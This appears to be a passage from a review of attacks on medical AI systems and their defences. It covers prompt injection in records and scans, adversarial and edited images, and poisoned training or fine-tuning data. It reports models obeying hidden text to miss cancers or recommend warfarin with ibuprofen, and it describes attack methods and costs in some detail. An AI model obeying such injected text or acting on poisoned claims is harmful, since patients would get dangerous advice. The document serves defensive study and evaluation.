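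The largest commercial models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that injections from a public contest between human attackers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents, which shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 invented scenarios. The agents had to make an assistant take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging vital signs during a conversation about booking a tutor.

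| Model under attack | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99 |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 99 each |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate filters around the Gemini models, so a finished product may do better. The injected instructions also had harmless goals, and a model that would log a blood pressure might still refuse a dangerous action. But clinical injections often look harmless too, so a model may not refuse them.

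The results depended heavily on which model ran the attack. With 150 attempts per scenario, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios. An unchanged assistant that passes a test this year could therefore fail the same test next year because attackers have better models.

### Limits on what the system may do

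Other defences limit the agent's actions, whatever text it has read, so they don't have to recognise an injection. Progent derives a set of permitted actions from the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the value back to the user. CaMeL tracks where information came from and stops untrusted text from triggering an important action.

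These limits held up best in Ma and colleagues' tests of ten defences. Attacks on Progent and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task, and neither design lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by more than 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes attack success rates of about 0.5–4.2% from adaptive tests by Progent's developers. Ma and colleagues reached a higher but still low rate of 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini.

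The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, and at most 63.9% when the user named the action. A clinician who asks an agent to carry out the plan in a discharge letter takes more risk than one who asks it to book a cardiology appointment.

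Limits on actions do much less to prevent bad advice. An assistant that summarises referral letters must have permission to read letters and write summaries, and those permissions are enough to produce the false claim about ibuprofen in the earlier example.

### A second model or a panel

Hospitals often have a second doctor check the first doctor's work, and several research systems do the same with language models. Sakib and colleagues tested two of these systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case and assigns it to one simulated clinician or a team. In MedAgents, simulated specialists discuss a case until they agree.

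The panels did not consistently protect against attacks. With Qwen, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%).

A vote improves accuracy when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose five panel members each get 20% of cases wrong, independently of one another. The chance that at least three are wrong about the same case is

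$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k}\approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. If they all get the same cases wrong, the panel is wrong 20% of the time and the vote has achieved nothing.

A false note in the record that misleads one member of a team of AI agents will probably mislead the rest, because they all read the same note and run on the same underlying model. In an MDAgents team running on Llama, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds of records with one. Under attack, the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. Discussion can't correct the mistake if no member has seen a clean copy of the record.

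A second model is more useful if it is given different information from the first. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, built a monitor that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. A separate judge model reads the translation without access to the record. In one test, a directive hidden in hospital discharge letters made Gemma-3-27B leave out the patient's illnesses. The judge detected 49 of 50 cases from the translated activity but only 2 of 50 from Gemma's answers, which looked like ordinary reassurance. It raised one false alarm in 50 clean records.

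But the monitor missed most cases of a subtler attack that used control tokens (special tokens that mark off parts of the context). This attack made the model recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in all 50 cases, and the judge flagged only 7. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal activity, which hospitals using a commercial model over the internet do not normally have.

### Testing judgments against findings

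Sakib and colleagues designed a defence that starts after the system gives an initial answer and controls what the checking model receives. It follows clinicians' practice of separating findings (symptoms, examination results and test results) from judgments (diagnoses, recommendations and instructions) in their notes.

1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgment.
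2. A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the initial answer or rules out an alternative. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the initial answer, and its instructions tell it to disregard who is supposed to have made each claim.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what remains.

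In the earlier example of a newborn exposed to HIV, the record includes a detectable viral load, which puts the baby at high risk. The note that cites expert consensus to support reassurance fails the test, and the system again recommends zidovudine.

The method works because models usually reject a false claim when they judge it separately, as the previous section described. Keeping the findings apart also prevents the false claim from being used as evidence for itself. When the researchers removed that separation, the expert-consensus attack's success rate rose from 10% to 33–40%. The method also disregards the source of a claim, so an official-sounding source gives it no advantage.

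The table gives attack success on the licensing-exam questions, averaged over the eight attacks. PromptArmor was the best existing defence for every system.

| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Findings-based check | Accuracy without an attack: no defence / findings-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9% / 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3% / 89.0% |
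| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4% / 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2% / 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4% / 81.2% |

The defence also kept attack success to about 5% or less on MedMisBench. But on MPIB, which uses free text, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 27–34% to 12–20%.

The defence held up less well against adaptive attacks, which the researchers tried on 100 cases with Qwen. Attackers who knew the design and, for example, disguised a recommendation as a finding succeeded 3–14% of the time, compared with 19–52% without the defence. An attacker who did not know the design but could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answer succeeded 27–35% of the time, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The researchers did not test an attacker with both advantages, and five rewrites is far fewer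 than the 320 attempts that Kurakin and colleagues allowed. Someone adding text to a referral letter would rarely see the hospital's answer, but they could practise on their own copy of the system if it used public models, as this one does.

The running cost is low, about $2 per 1,000 exam records. The small model runs separately on each sentence, so a real patient's record, which may be hundreds of pages long, would cost far more to process.

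The defence's most important failure is that it deletes useful advice. When the researchers added a true consultation note to the exam questions, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it was 93%. On the hardest MedMisBench questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence cut this to 52%. The checking model keeps only claims it can confirm, so the defence is most likely to delete a specialist's opinion when the model can't answer the question correctly itself, which is when the opinion is most useful.

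On records without added notes, the defence changed only 0.2% of correct answers. The rate may be higher in hospitals because the test used exam questions, which consist mostly of findings. Real records also contain many judgments by other clinicians, and the defence could wrongly delete any of them.

### If the attacker falsifies the findings

The defence assumes the findings are true. In the example of the woman taking warfarin, a false protocol recommending ibuprofen is a judgment, and a model with ordinary medical knowledge should reject it. But the attacker could instead write that her doctors stopped the warfarin in March. This is a finding, so the defence would keep it, and a recommendation of ibuprofen would then pass the test. The software might also delete a correct warning against ibuprofen from elsewhere in the record, because the findings would no longer support it.

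Sakib and colleagues exclude altered findings from their defence and say that hospitals have to check them at the source of the data. A pharmacy's dispensing records could show that the woman still collects warfarin, and a laboratory's own system could confirm a test result. Such checks need a second record that the attacker can't reach, and there may not be one for a symptom the patient reports or a scan from an outside clinic.

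## Attacks carried in medical images

Someone who can alter a medical scan has three main options. They can make pixel changes that a radiologist can't see but that cause a model to give the wrong answer. They can add or remove a tumour. They can also write words into the image to target a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text).

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier calculates its answer from the brightness of each pixel, so an attacker who knows the calculation can work out which way to move every pixel to make the answer worse. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, as before. The loss must now be a smooth one, such as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, with one number per pixel, that solves

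$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \ell(m(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Nobody can try every possible $\delta$, but the gradient gives a good approximation. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and for small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. To make this sum as large as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up where $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative:

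$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It changes the image in a single step. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and limit the total change to each pixel to $\epsilon$.

A toy cancer detector shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it reads a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all), with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds everything up with a constant to get a score $s$, and reports a cancer probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. One patient's scan scores 1.5, a probability of 82%. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, in each case by 1/255, the smallest step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The score falls by

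$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.97$$

to −0.47, and the probability drops to 39%. If the attacker had instead moved each pixel up or down at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.009. The deliberate change is 224 times as powerful as random noise of the same size. A developer therefore can't infer much about attacks from a benchmark such as *MedFM-Robust* (2026), which measures how medical models cope with 40 kinds of ordinary image degradation.

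Since Finlayson and colleagues' work in 2019, researchers have repeatedly found this weakness in chest X-ray classifiers. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), one pattern of changes can work on many images, so an attacker does not need to create a new one for each patient.

Attackers can't calculate gradients for the largest commercial models because companies keep the parameters private. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) instead used four public image models to calculate the changes, then tested the altered images on six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered only the background of 1,000 medical images, away from any lesion, and changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps.

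A language model then scored the answers out of 1, giving high scores to diagnoses that were wrong but plausible. The average was 0.79 for the open model InternVL-8B and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are not error rates, so they don't show how many patients would be misdiagnosed. The results for GPT-5 are harder to use because the paper's text and table disagree about how well rival attacks did. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, one medical model gave the wrong label more than 90% of the time under attack, though it might have misread some of those X-rays anyway.

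The attack also weakened when its changes to the image were harder to see. When the limit on those changes was lowered from 16 brightness steps to 4, the average score for the open model Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

An adversarial example that fools the model still shows the disease. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a radiologist who looks at the scan may easily notice that the model's answer doesn't match it. An attacker who wants to mislead the radiologist too has to change what the scan shows.

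### Scans with a lesion added or removed

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues built software (*CT-GAN*, 2019) that cuts a small block out of a CT scan of the lungs and fills the gap with invented tissue. One version, trained on large nodules, added cancers, while the other, trained on tiny benign nodules, removed cancers.

Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added cancer, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with a cancer removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. A prize-winning cancer-detection model flagged all 30 added cancers and missed 26 of the 30 removed ones. These counts come from the paper's patient-by-patient results. The paper's text gives a higher success rate for removal, 94–96%, and wrongly says that every altered scan fooled the model.

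Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists were still fooled by added cancers 60% or 70% of the time and by removed cancers 87% or 90% of the time; the paper gives different figures in different places. Neither set of figures is precise, because there were only five scans of each kind. The radiologists did better against a cruder attack, in which the researchers pasted in a real nodule from another patient. One radiologist identified all ten of these scans but also called three genuine scans fake.

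Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment with mammograms. The altered images changed a diagnostic model's answer in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had originally got right. Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and adding one in 209 of 319. When asked whether each image was real, five breast radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Being asked probably made them more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. After a training session with 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real mammograms.

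If the added tissue looks like cancer, a model or radiologist reporting cancer has read the image correctly, so it is slightly misleading to say that the image fools the model. The data itself is false, as was the claim that the patient had stopped taking warfarin, and a more robust model would not help.

AI can now generate an entire medical image. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 17 noticed synthetic images before the researchers mentioned them. Once told, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of images in a set made with ChatGPT and 70% in a set of chest X-rays from a specialised generator. More experienced radiologists did no better. The synthetic images tended to look too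 perfect, with smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. An edited scan may offer fewer of these clues, because most of it comes from a real patient.

Mirsky and colleagues had to build their own editing software, but researchers now make similar tools for ordinary purposes. *RoentMod* (2025) adds chosen diseases to real chest X-rays so that developers can test their models, and two readers judged 745 of 800 edited X-rays realistic. In *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* (2024), a radiologist with 14 years' experience was asked to tell real CT tumours from synthetic ones and mistook 44.1% of the synthetic ones for real. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes replacing lesions with healthy-looking tissue as a routine way to prepare scans for other software.

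*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that these models can go on describing a lesion that has been removed from the image. This is worrying because such a model was apparently not relying on the lesion in the first place, so its unchanged answer doesn't show that it detected the tampering.

### Text hidden in an image

A vision-language model converts an image into a form it processes with the rest of its context, so it can treat words in a scan like words in a letter. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (February 2025), Clusmann and colleagues tested this with images from 18 patients with confirmed, visually obvious cancers. They used three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and pathology slides.

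The researchers asked four models to describe the image. The injected text told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The researchers placed this text in the user's message, in the image itself, or in an earlier image in the same chat. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer, with the three placements combined.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
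|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper reports 594 attacks, but the sample sizes for the right-hand column add up to 509. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment measured missed cancers and not false alarms. The increase in missed cancers averaged 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy and 61% for pathology slides. Text in an earlier image did less harm than text in the message or in the scan under discussion.

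Making the text harder for people to see also made it less effective against some models. When the researchers wrote in dark grey on black, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed the faint text about as often as the clear text.

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defenses: adding a sentence that asked the model to keep to the highest ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content, and combining the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 35 of 54 (64.8%) to 15 of 54 (27.8%).

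All four models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. They then added one word naming the opposite diagnosis, either in small type in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata (descriptive fields stored with the image). Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. The models' confidence did not change, and they gave the same wrong answer in 98–100% of repeated queries, so a user who checked by asking three times would have been falsely reassured.

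Güler and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because their attacker knew the true diagnosis of every lesion. The models also performed close to chance (50%) without the attack. Models that uncertain may rely more on a written label, so the result doesn't show that one word would hide an obvious tumour. The older experiment is better evidence of that, because GPT-4o recognised 78% of its obvious cancers without the injection but missed 89% with it.

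Cross-checking can also fail with medical images, as it did with the panels of language models. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks up similar skin photographs before a vision-language model decides whether a lesion is cancerous. They tested it with two small open models, using faint text written across the lesion as the attack.

| System | Balanced accuracy, clean images | With blur or compression | With injected text |
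|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model alone | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Agent that searches with the whole photograph | 77% | 68% | 27% |
| Agent that crops to the lesion first | 77% | 68% | 25% |

The agent's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) was slightly higher than the model's alone on clean images and much lower under attack. In one example, cropping enlarged the text from about 3 pixels high to about 9, and the search tool could only read text above roughly 6 pixels. The search tool and the model gave the same wrong answer in 55% of all cases with cropping, compared with 35% without it. Because there are only two possible answers, the tool and the model always match when both are wrong, so a check for disagreement cannot catch these errors.

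Text can also get into an image by accident. Güler and colleagues mention diagnoses left on teaching slides and labels that hospital software adds when it exports a picture. Paul and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such accidental injections in real pathology images.

### What access each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What they need | Whom it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
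| Adversarial example | Many pixels, each by a little | The model's parameters, or a similar public model | The model |
| Added or removed lesion | One region of the scan | Image-editing software trained on such scans | The model and the radiologist |
| Hidden text | A few words in the picture or metadata | The knowledge that a vision-language model will read it | The model |

Hiding text in an image is the easiest of these attacks. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) finds that on large models it has advantages over gradient-based changes and needs little computing power. Adding a lesion to the image takes more effort but works even in a hospital that uses no AI.

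The attacker always has to get access to the file before the model reads it. Patients often bring scans from outside imaging centres on unprotected discs, and a patient committing insurance fraud could alter their own scans. Other scans arrive through a shared server. Inside the hospital, scans travel from the scanner to a central image archive, where an intruder could alter any patient's images. Clusmann and colleagues note that if the hospital uses a commercial model over the internet, a malicious browser extension could change the request as it is sent.

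Mirsky and colleagues showed that an attack through a hospital's own network was practical. With the hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the image archive. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the network carried unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was not common practice. They also found 1,849 medical image servers that anyone could reach from the internet. These findings date from 2019, and hospitals may have improved since.

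### Training and guarantees against small changes

Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial examples. At each step of training, the developer's software searches for a damaging change to the image and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it gives the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(m_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

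The expression in the brackets is the adversarial loss from the start of this section, so the developer trains the model directly for low adversarial risk. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), this training cut the success rate of a strong attack to 7% for a model that detects faint objects in CT scans, and to 13% when the training also covered the objects' location. The model's ordinary performance did not suffer. But the scans showed a phantom, a manufactured test object much simpler than a patient. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* also notes that chest X-ray classifiers stay partly vulnerable after such training.

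Developers can also clean up the image before it reaches the model. When Ghosh and colleagues tried such defences, such as adding random noise, their attack's average score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical model.

Both methods could miss a harmful change that a better search would find. A certified bound rules this out by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof is easy for the toy detector described earlier. One brightness step can lower its score by at most 1.97, so a change of less than about three-quarters of a step can't bring a score of 1.5 below zero.

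Deep networks need a less direct method. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies (more than half) would get that answer, no change with a total length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and a change's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. Moving all 50,176 pixels of a small grey image by one brightness step already gives a length of 0.88, and moving them by 16 steps gives 14. The guarantee is real but covers only very faint attacks when they spread over the whole image. An added tumour would usually exceed the limit too, and there the old answer would no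 longer be the right one for the picture.

### Removing text and signing images

Hidden text is easier to find than an adversarial pattern because text-detection software already exists. Paul and colleagues ran a text detector on the full-size photographs, and it caught 83% of the injected images while flagging 5% of the clean ones. They fixed the wording and appearance of the text in advance, so an attacker who could experiment with the detector would probably evade it more often. Stripping the metadata before the model reads the file should stop the version of the attack that uses metadata.

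A developer can also make the model less sensitive to writing in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this in a skin-lesion model. Attacks had reduced the model's accuracy on melanomas by up to 22%, and the defence recovered up to 19.3%. But some writing on medical images is useful, such as the letter that marks the left or right side of the body, and either defence could stop the model from using it.

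Digital signatures protect against all three attacks if someone alters the file after the scanner has produced it. The scanner calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The hospital's software recalculates the code when it opens the file, and a change to a single pixel makes the two codes differ. The standard format for medical images, DICOM, already allowed signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them. RSNA was still recommending them in 2026, along with invisible watermarks. A watermark is a faint signal in the image. Tampering disturbs the signal, so it can show where someone changed the image, but it also adds noise to the scan.

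A signature only proves that the file hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. An intruder who controls the scanner's computer could alter the image before it is signed. Compressing or resizing a scan also breaks the signature, so a hospital has to check the signature before any such processing. Many outside clinics would probably keep sending unsigned scans from older machines, and the hospital would have to trust those scans or repeat them, which for a CT scan means another dose of radiation.

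## False medical claims planted in training data

A false claim planted in training data can affect every answer a model later gives on that subject, in every hospital that uses the model, whereas an altered scan or referral letter affects one patient at a time. The attacker also doesn't need access to patient records to plant the claim.

### How a model learns something false

To train a language model to predict the next token, the software adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible over all the training text:

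$$-\sum_n \log P_\theta(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true. Suppose the training data contain many sentences that begin "The first-choice drug for this infection is". A share $q$ of them end with a dangerous drug and the rest with the right one. If the model gives the dangerous drug a probability of $p$, its average loss on that word is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

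which is smallest when $p=q$. If an attacker wrote a tenth of those sentences, the model that best fits the data would name the dangerous drug about one time in ten, whoever asked. The question needs no trigger phrase.

Real models also learn from related text, so they don't copy frequencies this neatly. But the calculation shows that the attacker's share of the text on one topic matters more than their share of the whole training set. A rarely discussed drug should be an easier target than high blood pressure.

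An attacker can plant a false claim in the web text used for pretraining or in the fine-tuning examples, or can edit a fact stored in the trained model.

### Web text used in first training

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's research database, which outsiders can't easily alter. But a significant share comes from ordinary web pages archived in Common Crawl, and outsiders can easily alter that content.

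According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They attacked some topics and kept others as controls. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles on each attacked topic, in the style of research papers, and its safety training did not prevent this. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100.

The researchers then trained six poisoned models from scratch, along with a clean model for comparison. Each poisoned model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens, in batches of about a million, with 0.5% or 1% of each batch drawn from the false articles. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on other medical subjects too.

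In a further experiment, the researchers used a lower dose of false articles about vaccines. The smallest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters. Tangermann quotes the result in *Poison the AI Well*: replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but clean models also make errors, so the increase better measures the attack's effect.

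To measure harm, Alber and colleagues gave each model the start of a sentence about a topic's treatment, risks or symptoms and let it write the rest. Reviewers judged hundreds of these passages. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written each passage.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on five medical benchmarks, including questions from licensing exams. Benchmark questions cover all of medicine, so wrong answers on a few topics barely affect the total score. Models this small also tend to score near chance on medical exams, which leaves little room for a drop. But Tian and Rizoiu found the same pattern in a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B. When trained on false statements about capital cities, it scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on a 14,042-question general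 benchmark than the same model trained on true statements.

Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, adding a relevant PubMed abstract to its context, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two results are weak evidence about how a finished assistant would respond, because the poisoned model had not been trained to follow instructions.

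Training a model to follow instructions may greatly weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. At a dose of 0.001%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. A larger share of the effect survived in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters. The study tested mild preferences rather than dangerous falsehoods, but its results suggest that the vaccine experiment may overstate the risk from a finished product.

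### The cost of getting text into the training set

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write. The attacker would also have to get the articles into the training data. NYU Langone, where the research took place, suggests that an attacker could hide them in the invisible code of web pages just before a scheduled crawl.

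Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for a different method, posting comments on other people's websites. They simulated the posts on archived pages and passed the results through the public filters of a real training set:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page takes comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

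An attacker who posts only on pages that take comments can ignore the first factor, which raises a comment's chance of survival to about 4%. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so reaching 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens would take about 10 million posts, of which 400,000 would survive. Those 10 million posts are well beyond the 100,000 to 1 million pages that Graf and colleagues considered practical for planting a backdoor, which may need only 250 documents.

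Poisoning an obscure topic would take far fewer comments. Still, an attacker has easier options against an assistant that looks things up. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* judges that for such tools, prompt injection at the point of use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

A developer who can't find the false text among trillions of tokens can check the model's answers instead. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of two concepts and the relationship between them. Their graph, BIOS, came from PubMed and held 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts after they removed synonyms.

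1. GPT-4 reads the answer and extracts each medical claim as a triplet, such as "aspirin / treats / haemorrhagic stroke".
2. A smaller language model, trained on PubMed searches, turns each part of the triplet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, it uses only that.
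3. The software looks for the matched triplet in the graph. A claim that is there counts as true, and one that is missing counts as potentially harmful.
4. If the claim contains a negative, the software reverses the verdict. The graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for haemorrhagic stroke, so "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

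$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.803\times 0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx 0.857$$

F1 takes no account of how many harmless passages the screen correctly leaves alone, but the other published figures make it possible to work this out. Let $h$ be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed $0.081h$ of all passages, and a precision of 80.3% implies false alarms on another $0.225h$. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%, so these errors add up to 21.9%:

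$$0.081h+0.225h=0.219$$

This gives $h\approx 0.71$, so 29% of all passages were harmless and about 16% were false alarms. The screen therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages. If a hospital used it on 1,000 answers, 10 of them harmful, it would catch about 9 of the harmful answers but also flag around 560 good ones, and clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings.

Extracting claims more accurately would help only a little. The F1 score for individual claims was 80.5% when GPT-4 extracted them and 83.3% when they were extracted manually, but 99.3% for claims taken from the graph or made by scrambling its facts. Most errors therefore seem to come from matching ordinary medical language to the graph, or from facts missing from the graph. For example, a true statement about a drug too new to be in the graph would fail the check.

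The screen would also miss some dangerous advice because its triplets don't include doses or the patient's circumstances. "Ibuprofen treats pain" is true in general but harmful to the woman on warfarin in the earlier example. The screen also can't detect an omission, such as a missing drug warning, because it checks only what the answer contains. NYU Langone says the screen is easy to run on consumer hardware in near-real time, although the published version relies on GPT-4 for its first step.

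### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

An attacker who controls a fine-tuning set can change a model more sharply because these sets are small. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (October 2025) compared this attack with a malicious prompt hidden from the user. They summarised 1,200 hospital discharge notes, using 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

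The attacks had three aims: to discourage COVID-19 vaccination (prevention), to recommend ibuprofen together with warfarin (treatment), and to order unnecessary scans (diagnosis). The researchers first used malicious prompts to make GPT-4 write bad answers with plausible explanations, then fine-tuned models on those answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
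|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The two attacks had similar effects on most models, but not on PMC-Llama, a medical model that followed instructions poorly. It recommended the dangerous drugs 11.4% of the time when given a malicious prompt and 74.1% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. Newer models were no safer, and Llama-3.3 70B was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models.

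Every fine-tuning example in the table's last column was poisoned. When Yang and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack weakened, so an insider who could add only a few bad answers would achieve much less. The results apply to an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then offers it to hospitals. Such a model would be easy to detect with the right test, because it gives the bad advice to most patients.

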